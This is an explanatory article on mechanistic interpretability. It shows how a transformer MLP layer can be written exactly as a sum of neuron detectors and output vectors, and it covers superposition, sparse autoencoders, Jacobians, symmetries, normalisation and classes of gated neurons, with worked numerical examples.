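# Decomposing a neural network layer into feature detectors and output projections

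## Background: how layers read and write vectors

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, or vector, into another using its weights, which are numbers set during training. Many layers can be split into small units that all work the same way. Each unit has a detector, which responds to some pattern in the layer's input, and an output vector (or output projection), which is a fixed list of numbers. The more strongly the detector responds, the more of the output vector the unit adds to the layer's output. Splitting layers into units is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computation inside a trained network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares mechanistic interpretability to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

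Most of this work deals with language models. A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The standard design for language models is the transformer, and researchers have focused mostly on decomposing its feed-forward layers, usually called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers.

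### Vectors, directions and the dot product

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers it contains. The vector (3, 4) has dimension 2 and describes an arrow that goes 3 steps across and 4 steps up, with length 5. A direction is where an arrow points, regardless of its length. A vector of length 1, such as d = (0.6, 0.8), is a convenient way to write a direction.

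The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and d, it is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, the full length of the vector (3, 4), because (3, 4) points along d. For (4, −3), which is at a right angle to d, it is 0, and for (−3, −4) it is −5. So the dot product with a direction measures how much of that direction a vector contains, and it is negative if the vector points the other way.

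The dot product of an input with a fixed list of weights d is a crude detector, since a high result means that the pattern d is strongly present. Adding a constant, called the bias, sets a threshold. With a bias of −2, the result is positive only when the dot product is greater than 2. A matrix is a stack of such weight lists, and multiplying a vector by a matrix computes all the dot products at once.

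A dot product also depends on the vector's length. The vector (10, 0) points in a different direction from d, but its dot product with d is 6, higher than that of (3, 4), because (10, 0) is longer. Transformers have a step that deals with this, described below.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer begins by looking up a vector for each token in the text, the token's embedding. From then on there is one running vector per position, and a stack of blocks (12 to 96 or more) adds to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP layer, and for the vector x at one position the block computes

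x_mid = x + Attention(norm(x), norm of the earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(norm(x_mid))

where "norm" is the rescaling step that the next paragraphs explain. Both layers only ever add. In this field, to "read" from the stream means to take dot products with it, and to "write" to it means to add a vector.

Attention moves information between positions. In the same textbook's chapter on transformers, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." The embedding of "it" contains nothing about chickens. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. At the position of "it", each head computes vectors from the streams at that position and every earlier one, then uses dot products between these vectors to score each position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds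 a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream at "it", and this mix can include information about the chicken.

The MLP layer moves nothing between positions. It applies the same weights at every position, each time to that position's vector alone. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple curve and multiplies by a second matrix:

MLP(x) = W_out · f(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

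In the original transformer, the MLP layer's input had 512 dimensions and its middle had 2,048. The middle is still typically about four times as wide as the stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters (its weights and biases). Their 2021 paper mostly left these layers out, which they called a major weakness.

Modern transformers normalise the stream before each attention or MLP layer. The classic method, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Llama 2 and other recent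 models use it. Ignoring the learned scale, RMSNorm turns the vectors (3, 4) and (10, 0) from the example above into about (0.85, 1.13) and (1.41, 0). Their dot products with d are now 1.41 and 0.85, so the vector that points along d has the larger one. Detectors in a transformer therefore respond to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length.

Normalisation complicates the analysis because it divides by a number that depends on the entire vector, so anything a layer writes to the residual stream slightly changes how every later detector reads everything else. Analysts usually treat this divisor as a constant for the input at hand, which makes the normalisation linear. They can fold the learned scale and shift into the next layer's weights.

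Because layers only add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. A vector that layer 3 adds is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. The dot product of one unit's output vector with a later unit's detector therefore shows whether the first unit directly affects the second. A large positive product means that the earlier unit pushes the later one up. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They leave out effects that pass through the layers in between.

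In the last step, the model again takes dot products, this time between the final stream (normalised once more) and a vector stored for each token in its vocabulary. These dot products are the next-token scores, or logits, which softmax turns into probabilities. The final stream is a sum, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component that wrote to the stream. If a unit's output vector points along the vocabulary vector for "Obama", the unit raises the score of "Obama" whenever it is active.

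### Neurons

The function f in the middle of the MLP layer is called the nonlinearity or activation function. The simplest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many language models instead use GELU or Swish (also called SiLU). These are smooth curves that stay close to ReLU for large inputs but dip slightly below zero for moderately negative ones.

A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of the layer, after the nonlinearity, and its value on a given input is its activation. Each neuron has a detector, which is a row of W_in with a bias, and an output vector, which is a column of W_out. The layer's output is the sum of the output vectors, each weighted by its neuron's activation.

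The middle of an MLP layer has what researchers call a privileged basis, meaning that its individual axes, the neurons, are special in a way that the residual stream's axes are not. Ferrando and colleagues give the standard argument. If the layer had no nonlinearity, one could rotate the middle vector in any way, undo the rotation in the second matrix and get exactly the same output, so no set of axes would be special. The same is true of the residual stream, because one can rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour, although normalisation complicates this a little. ReLU breaks the symmetry because it acts on each number separately, so it would remove different parts of a rotated vector. It is therefore reasonable to ask what a single neuron responds to, though the answer may not be simple.

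### Features, and why they share neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, in which case it is called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation to work from 2013, in which Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in image models were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

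A neuron can mix several features together, though "feature" has no agreed definition. Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Korean. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and is written with one of them in mind, roughly that a feature is a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron of its own. The paper also adopts the hypothesis that each feature has a direction, and that when several features are present, the network's vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present.

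In a space of 512 dimensions, at most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. The smallest case in *Toy Models* stores two features, a and b, in one number, h = a − b. The network recovers a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h). If a = 0.8 and b is absent, then h = 0.8 and the network correctly recovers 0.8 and 0. If b = 0.5 and a is absent, then h = −0.5 and it correctly recovers 0 and 0.5. But if both are present, then h = 0.3 and it recovers 0.3 and 0, so it underestimates a and loses b, an error called interference.

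Storing both features this way works well if they rarely occur together. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are present on only one input in ten thousand, so the network can store both with almost no mistakes. If both are present most of the time, storing only the more important one works better. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained tiny networks on this problem, with an abrupt switch between the two solutions as they varied how rare and how important the features were. The ReLU also matters because it sets the unwanted negative number to zero; a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

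Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four kinds of context, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each has its own correct next token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss (the penalty that training tries to lower) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore push the neuron to respond to two unrelated contexts, even though the example has no overlapping directions. The same group also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got neurons that they couldn't cleanly interpret.

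### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that don't match the neurons, one can try to find the directions afterwards. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on vectors recorded from the model. For a recorded vector x it computes a set of feature activations

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

and then rebuilds the vector from them:

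x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + …

Here e_i is the detector of feature i, c_i is its bias, d_i is its direction, and b is a constant vector. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero on any given input, which makes the autoencoder sparse. Without sparsity, many combinations of features would give the same x, because there are more features than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They tried between 512 and 131,072 features and studied one set of 4,096 in detail.

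A sparse autoencoder has the same shape as an MLP layer, with detectors followed by output vectors, but it is trained to reproduce its own input. It therefore decomposes a state of the network without showing how a layer turned one state into the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, note that an autoencoder's feature is typically a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing how one feature produces another across an MLP layer can mean following more neurons than anyone could check. They instead use a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to predict the layer's output from its input.

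### What the parts are for

Changing the prompt and observing the answer is one way to investigate why a model behaved in a certain way, but examining its units allows more specific questions. A unit's detector, together with the texts on which the unit is most active, gives evidence about what triggers a behaviour. Its output vector shows how the unit affects later detectors or the next-token scores. If the unit is one of the model's own neurons, its detector and output vector correspond to particular weights, which an engineer could edit to try to weaken the behaviour.

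Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether the language model Llama 3.1 8B chose a singular or a plural verb on a standard test. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons that supplied the intermediate step from the city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations.

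Some units are parts of the layer itself, either neurons, singly or in groups, or simple pieces of its weight matrices. Others are learned and belong to a second network, such as a transcoder, trained to imitate the layer. Neurons are what the model actually computes with, but many are polysemantic. Learned units are often easier to name, but they only approximate the original layer. Arora and colleagues also object that they leave errors nobody can interpret, that their features split or absorb one another, and that they require extra training. Researchers disagree about which kind to prefer. Dunefsky and colleagues take polysemanticity as a reason to move from neurons to learned features, whereas Arora and colleagues found that explaining verb agreement took about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features when they measured the neurons at the right place in the layer and used a better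 method of assigning credit.

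## Writing a layer exactly as a sum of detectors and output vectors

The usual formula for an MLP layer has two matrices in it, and a little rearranging turns it into a sum with one term per neuron. Write the layer as

y = W_out · f(W_in · x + b) + c

where x is the layer's input, b and c are biases, and f acts on each number separately. Let the detector k_i be row i of W_in and the output vector v_i be column i of W_out. Multiplying W_in by x takes the dot product of x with each row, so neuron i has the activation f(k_i · x + b_i), whatever the other rows are. Multiplying W_out by the list of activations adds up the columns of W_out, each scaled by its own activation. So

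y = Σ_i f(k_i · x + b_i) v_i + c

where Σ_i means adding over all the neurons.

The sum equals the layer's output exactly on every input, because it is the same arithmetic in a different order. This holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so being able to write a layer this way is no evidence that it has learned anything orderly.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) derive this sum for transformers in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* and call each term a sub-update. The 12-layer version of the language model GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer, so its layers add 36,864 such terms to the stream at every position. Many newer models, including Llama 3.1, use gated neurons, whose activation is the product f(g_i · x)(u_i · x). Each gated neuron has two read directions, g_i and u_i, but still adds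 a multiple of one output vector, so the sum is still exact.

### A worked example

Take a layer with three ReLU neurons, no biases, and the input x = (2, 1).

| Unit | Detector | Dot product with x | Activation | Output vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 6) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (3, 3), the layer's output. Unit 3 has the longest output vector but adds nothing here, because its detector gives a negative number, which ReLU turns into zero. Units 1 and 2 partly cancel in the second coordinate, where unit 1 adds 6 and unit 2 subtracts 3.

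### The Jacobian

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. Differentiating the sum term by term gives

J(x) = Σ_i f′(k_i · x + b_i) v_i k_iᵀ

Here f′ is the slope of f, and v_i k_iᵀ is an outer product, the matrix whose entry in row r and column s is entry r of v_i times entry s of k_i. Multiplying this matrix by any vector z gives (k_i · z) v_i, which is what the unit would add if it had no nonlinearity or bias. ReLU has slope 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so the Jacobian of a ReLU layer is the sum of the outer products of the active units.

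In the example, the outer product for unit 1 has rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), and the one for unit 2 has rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their sum J has rows (1, 1) and (2, −1). Multiplying J by x gives (2 + 1, 4 − 1) = (3, 3), which is the layer's output. Multiplying J by nearby inputs also gives the layer's output. For the input (2.1, 1), both are (3.1, 3.2).

This stops working once a unit switches on or off. Unit 3 switches on when the input's second coordinate is larger than its first. At (1, 2), the old J gives (3, 0), but the layer outputs (8, 5). The Jacobian at that point includes unit 3 and has rows (−4, 6) and (−3, 4), which give (8, 5).

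J · x equals the output only because the example uses ReLU and has no biases. With biases, one must add c and the term b_i v_i for every active unit. With GELU, the match fails even without biases. For an input of 1, GELU outputs 0.84, but its slope times the input is 1.08. For gated neurons, Arora and colleagues show that if the nonlinearity is treated as a constant multiplier, the Jacobian times the input is exactly twice each activation, because the activation is a product of two readings that both scale in proportion to the input. They halve the gradient to correct for this.

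### What can change without changing the output

Different weights can compute the same layer function. Reordering the neurons leaves the function unchanged, as long as the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out move together. With ReLU, so does multiplying a detector and its bias by any positive number and dividing the output vector by the same number. In the example, changing unit 2's detector to (10, 10) and its output vector to (0.1, −0.1) raises its activation from 3 to 30, but its contribution is still (3, −3). So a large activation alone does not make a unit important. Geva and colleagues rank units by the size of the activation times the length of the output vector, a product that rescaling does not change.

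GELU does not allow this rescaling. Its value at 2 is 1.95, while twice its value at 1 is 1.68. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) find in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that GELU and SiLU neurons allow only reordering, while gated neurons also allow some rescaling. This is because one of a gated neuron's two readings never passes through the nonlinearity, so a factor can move from that reading into the output vector.

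Reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change the outer products v_i k_iᵀ. This is why Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls the Jacobian of a ReLU layer in some sense a natural standard form of its weights. Computing the Jacobian over many inputs also shows which neurons are active together. In the note, which he describes as very preliminary, Olah uses the Jacobian to push a replacement layer towards working in the same way as the original.

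Other changes can also leave a layer's outputs the same. If two neurons have the same detector and bias, only the sum of their output vectors matters, so one can move any amount from one to the other. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) notes that one can add any vector at a right angle to all the inputs in the data to a network's input weights without affecting its outputs on that data. The same reasoning applies to a layer deep inside a model, so a detector may contain directions that make no difference on any real text. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), nobody knows in general when reordering and rescaling are the only freedoms. Where they are, *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that one can often recover a network's weights, up to those two changes, from the function it computes.

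### Why the neurons are special directions

An elementwise nonlinearity prevents us from freely rotating the neurons' inputs without changing what the layer computes. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive (1, −1). ReLU turns this into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No fixed matrix applied after the ReLU can correct the difference for every input.

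In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out, for various nonlinearities, which invertible matrices can be applied before the function with the same effect as applying some matrix after it. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only matrices that combine reordering with positive rescaling qualify, and with the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve), only those that reorder. They also prove that the neuron axes, up to sign, are the only directions that can belong to a finite set that every one of these ReLU symmetries maps to itself, which makes the neurons a privileged basis in a precise sense.

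One experiment used a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy. The inputs to one ReLU layer were transformed, everything up to that point was frozen, and the later layers were retrained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling of those inputs than after a random rotation.

One can still rotate the activations after the nonlinearity and undo the rotation in W_out. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes this and notes that the weights cannot fully absorb the rotation here, although they can in part of an attention layer. Computing the rotated activations requires computing the neurons first. Each rotated coordinate is a mixture of many neurons and generally has no single detector of the form f(k · x + b).

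All this concerns what the architecture allows, which might not affect what a network learns in training. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) gives evidence that it does. When networks were trained with activation functions designed to privilege a different set of directions, activations clustered around those directions instead of the usual neuron axes. Godfrey and colleagues found a related effect on interpretability. Mixtures of neurons were harder to match to human concepts than single neurons where the image model had a ReLU, but were just as interpretable in two models without an activation function at that point.

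The layer's output, by contrast, is in the coordinates of the residual stream, which has no special axes. In their results on verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units when they counted neuron activations than when they counted coordinates of the MLP layer's output, and they suggest that the output's lack of special axes is the likely reason.

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) stresses that normalisation can limit the freedom to rotate the residual stream. RMSNorm divides by a number that depends only on the vector's length, so apart from its learned scale it is compatible with any rotation. Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the entries, which removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation must therefore leave that direction unchanged, unless one first moves the subtraction into the neighbouring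 weights.

### Folding in the normalisation

So far x has been the normalised vector that the layer receives. To read a detector against the residual stream itself, one has to move the normalisation into the weights. If RMSNorm has the learned scale γ and the divisor r(x), a detector k computes

k · RMSNorm(x) = (k ⊙ γ) · x / r(x)

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The folded detector is k ⊙ γ. If k = (1, 1) and γ = (2, 1), it is (2, 1), and for the stream vector (3, 4) it gives 10 / 3.54 = 2.83.

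Layer normalisation takes two more steps. Subtracting the average from the entries of x has the same effect as subtracting the average from the entries of k ⊙ γ, so one can centre the detector once instead of centring every input. The learned shift β adds the constant k · β to the bias. Only the division by the standard deviation remains, and all the layer's detectors share this single number at each position.

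This number changes from input to input, which affects both the threshold of a neuron with a bias and the layer's Jacobian. A ReLU neuron with bias −2 activates when the folded dot product is greater than 2r(x), so the threshold is 2 if r(x) = 1 and 6 if r(x) = 3. Doubling the stream vector leaves the normalised vector, and therefore the layer's output, the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The derivative in the direction of x is then zero, so multiplying the full Jacobian by x gives zero rather than the output.

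The usual practice of holding the divisor fixed avoids this. It is the right choice for splitting up an output that the model has already produced, but it is less safe for predicting the effect of a large change to the stream, because the divisor would change too. The error may often be small, since *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that the divisors of a trained model vary little between examples. Elhage and colleagues also point out that effects passing through different sets of layers pass through different divisors, so their sizes are hard to compare.

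### Exact sums that are hard to understand

The derivation doesn't guarantee that the terms are few or meaningful. GELU and Swish almost never output exactly zero, so in most language models nearly every neuron adds something at every position. Geva and colleagues note that only a few terms have high weights for any one token, but that can still be a lot to read. For a single question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores, then selected by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They list the size of such circuits as a limitation of their method.

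The terms can also cancel. In the worked example, the three output vectors lie in a two-dimensional space, so different activations can give the same output. Setting the activations by hand to 1, 1.5 and 0.3 instead of 2, 3 and 0 would still give exactly (3, 3). In GPT-2 Small, W_out maps 3,072 activations to 768 output coordinates. Makelov and colleagues point out that it must therefore send at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the activation space, to zero.

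They show how this can mislead. If a sentence mentions Mary and John, in either order, and then has John give something to someone, GPT-2 Small can correctly continue it with "Mary". In one MLP layer, they searched for a single direction in the activations that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Copying the value along that direction from a prompt with the names in the other order reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average, yet copying all of the layer's activations did not reduce it. When they removed the part of the direction that W_out sends to zero, which cannot affect the output by itself, the reduction fell to 13.5%. The direction had two parts: one that differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, and one that affects the output but normally barely varies. Copying a value along the direction pushed the second part to unusual values.

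A feature can also be spread over several neurons, each of which takes part in other features. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats this as a main obstacle to reading weights directly, because what a neuron contributes to depends on the context. If one feature is active and uses 10 neurons, Olah would expect the Jacobian to have one large singular value (a measure of how strongly the layer responds along one direction) and nine small ones, which come from the other things those neurons help represent. The sum over neurons would have ten terms for that one feature.

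Splitting a layer's output into single output vectors can still make it easier to read. Geva and colleagues asked annotators to look for shared concepts among the 30 tokens that a vector promotes most. In GPT-2, the annotators could assign 37% of these tokens to a concept for single output vectors, 16% for random vectors and 12% for a layer's whole output. These figures exclude concepts made up of common function words and punctuation. Including them raises the figure for whole outputs to 46%, so the advantage of single output vectors depends on treating such concepts as uninformative.

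### Does the construction of features decompose?

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argues that a standard MLP layer does not decompose in a more important sense, because its activations cannot be written as a sum of separate effects of the input features. He assumes that the input is a sum of a few features, each a direction times a strength, and asks how they produce the features in the layer's activations. The activations equal W_in · x multiplied entry by entry by a "modifier vector" m(x), which contains all of the layer's nonlinearity. For ReLU, each entry of m(x) is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The general formula for m(x) divides each activation by the nonlinearity's input, so one has to run the layer to find m(x). Sharkey calls this circular and concludes that the input features interact all at once.

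The worked example shows the problem if we treat its input as two features, (1, 0) with strength 2 and (0, 1) with strength 1. The first feature alone gives the output (2, 4), and the second alone gives (6, 4). These outputs add up to (8, 8), but the two features together give (3, 3), mainly because the first feature keeps unit 3 switched off.

Adding a correction for each pair of features is not enough in general either. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q + r − 2), where p, q and r are each 1 if their feature is present and 0 otherwise. Any one or two features give 0, so all the single effects and pair corrections are 0. All three together give 1, but the sum gives 0. Sharkey proposes bilinear layers, which multiply two linear readings of the input and so need only pair corrections.

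His argument rules out a fixed table of each input feature's effect on the output, with the effects added up. It does not affect the sum over neurons, because splitting the output by neuron requires no assumption about input features. It also leaves room for a local account. Once we know which ReLU neurons are on for a given input, the layer is linear near that input (apart from constants), and each feature's share is easy to calculate.

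The charge of circularity also seems too strong for ReLU. Neuron i is on exactly when k_i · x + b_i is positive, and that number is a sum with one term per input feature. An analyst can see which features push the neuron towards its threshold and by how much, but cannot divide the crossing of the threshold among them in a way that holds for every input. How much this matters in practice depends on how many features are present when a typical neuron is near its threshold, which the argument does not establish. Sharkey describes this part of his note as more speculative than the rest.

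## What a neuron detects and what it writes, read from its weights

A neuron's weights don't depend on the text the model processes, so an analyst can compare the neuron's detector with its output vector, or either with the vectors for individual tokens, without running the model. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the weight vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 language models in less than a minute per model. But an analyst can only predict what a neuron does from such a comparison, and the prediction can be wrong. The comparison is also more complicated for many newer models, because their gated neurons read the input in two directions.

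### Gated neurons

A gated neuron has a gate vector w_gate, a linear input vector w_in and an output vector w_out. For a normalised input x it computes

g = w_gate · x

u = w_in · x

activation = Swish(g) · u

where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)). An MLP layer built this way is a SwiGLU layer, and the Llama and OLMo models use it. The Gemma models use GeGLU, which has GELU in place of Swish.

If g is large and positive, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to g · u. If g is very negative, Swish(g) is close to zero, so the activation is also close to zero unless u is enormous. Between these extremes, Swish reaches a minimum of about −0.28.

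A gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, whereas a ReLU neuron can only add it. When g = 3, for example, the activation is 5.7 for u = 2 and −5.7 for u = −2. If the gate is slightly negative, the activation has the opposite sign to u and is usually small. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, so the sign of an activation is meaningful only together with the output vector.

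### One detector for each sign of activation

Two read directions would seem to rule out a single detector, but there is a way to recover one for strong activations. For any two numbers,

g · u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

Since g and u are both dot products with x, g + u is the dot product of x with w_gate + w_in, and g − u is its dot product with w_gate − w_in. So when the gate is well above zero, a strongly positive activation requires g + u to be large and g − u to be small in magnitude, and a strongly negative activation requires the reverse.

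The squares would allow the opposite inputs too, but the gate rules them out. Take w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1). The input (3, 3) points along the sum and gives an activation of 8.6. The input (−3, −3) would give the same g · u, but Swish(−3) is only −0.14, so the activation is just 0.4. The input (3, −3) points along the difference and gives −8.6. One gated neuron therefore acts like two units:

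| Sign of the activation | Detector | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | w_gate + w_in | a multiple of w_out |
| Negative | w_gate − w_in | a multiple of −w_out |

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reach nearly the same result from the gradient of the activation, which is about u w_gate + g w_in when the gate is wide open. If g and u are positive and similar in size, the gradient points along w_in + w_gate. For negative activations, however, they give the detector as w_in − w_gate, the opposite of the one in the table. Following the gradient raises the activation, which moves a negative activation closer to zero. In the example, a step from (3, −3) along w_in − w_gate to (2, −2) gives an activation of −3.5, while a step the other way to (4, −4) gives −15.7. The detector is therefore w_gate − w_in if the negative side is treated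 as a separate unit with a positive activation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared their formula with 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B. At high activations, the average gradient direction roughly matched the formula. Strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common, as expected if the two read vectors are nearly at right angles, which they were in the models surveyed. If c is the cosine between the read vectors, then for inputs of a given length, the largest positive value of g · u is (1 + c) / (1 − c) times the magnitude of the most negative value. The two magnitudes are equal when c = 0, and the positive one is three times as large when c = 0.5.

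The single detector is still an approximation. The inputs (3, 3) and (6, 0) have the same dot product with the sum of the two read vectors, but the second gives an activation of zero because u is zero. If one read vector is much longer than the other, the plain sum also points too close to the longer vector's direction. The input that maximises g · u lies along the sum of the two vectors when each is scaled to length 1.

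### Neurons that write what they read

The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For an ordinary neuron with one detector, a positive cosine between the detector and the output vector means the neuron adds more of what it has detected, and a negative cosine means it removes some.

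The cosine between a neuron's detector and its output vector doesn't measure how much of the detected direction the neuron adds or removes. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a detector k of length 1 and no bias, and its input x has a component of 2 along k. Ignoring normalisation, an output vector of −0.5k leaves a component of 1 in the residual stream, −k leaves 0, and −2k leaves −2, although the cosine is −1 in all three cases.

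Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, compared all the read and write directions in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J. He expected each layer's output vectors to match the detectors of the next few layers, but for most layers the best matches were in the same layer. Many neurons had output vectors aligned with their own detectors or opposed to them, and he called these "preserve" and "erase" neurons respectively. His explanation is that the residual stream has limited room, so the model has to clear out old information and protect information still in use from interference.

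Kearney then removed a few of these neurons from layer 1 of GPT-2, one at a time. With a preserve neuron in place, the whole MLP layer's output along that neuron's read direction correlated strongly with the value already there. Without the neuron, the correlation vanished or reversed. Erasure neurons narrowed the spread of values along their read directions and pulled those values towards zero. So a single neuron can make a large difference along one direction. But Kearney chose the layer that seemed to have the most such neurons, and he did not measure whether removing them changed the model's predictions.

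### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze extended the idea to gated neurons, which have three cosines, one for each pair of w_gate, w_in and w_out. They studied 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 2 and 3, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Yi families. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value exceeded 0.5, and sorted every neuron into one of six classes. The sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out doesn't matter, because reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out would flip it without changing the neuron's behaviour.

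| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | cos(w_gate, w_out), ignoring its sign | Effect when the gate is positive | Share of neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | Adds to the direction it detects | 0.07% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | Removes some of that direction | 0.24% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | Strengthens whatever is present along w_in, positive or negative | 34.7% |
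| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | Weakens whatever is present along w_in | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, in proportion to u | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | Writes a direction not much like either read vector | 54.6% |

The paper illustrates the conditional classes with a neuron whose w_in and w_out both represent the word "review" and whose w_gate represents the prediction of a verb. The neuron strengthens the model's tendency towards or against predicting "review", but only where the model predicts a verb.

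The threshold of 0.5 is far above chance, since two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But it is also loose, because at a cosine of 0.5 only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the read vector. Gerstner and Schütze rarely found cosines near 1 and take this to mean that the neurons add related information instead of copying their input. For example, a neuron that detects "Ireland" might write something closer to "Dublin". The name of the largest class is slightly misleading, because many of its neurons belong to clusters centred above or below zero.

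### From enrichment to depletion

In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama 3.2 3B, which Gerstner and Schütze treat as representative, a quarter of all neurons write along at least one of their read directions. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Fewer neurons in the late layers write along their read directions, and those that do are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

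The later layers lean towards depletion, but few of their neurons meet the definition of a depletion neuron. In OLMo-7B, only 847 of 352,256 neurons do. Conditional depletion neurons are more common in some models, and in OLMo-1B they make up 17% of layer 9 of 16. Models also differ in their first layers. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. The share then drops to almost zero before rising again to about 25% per layer around layers 11 to 17.

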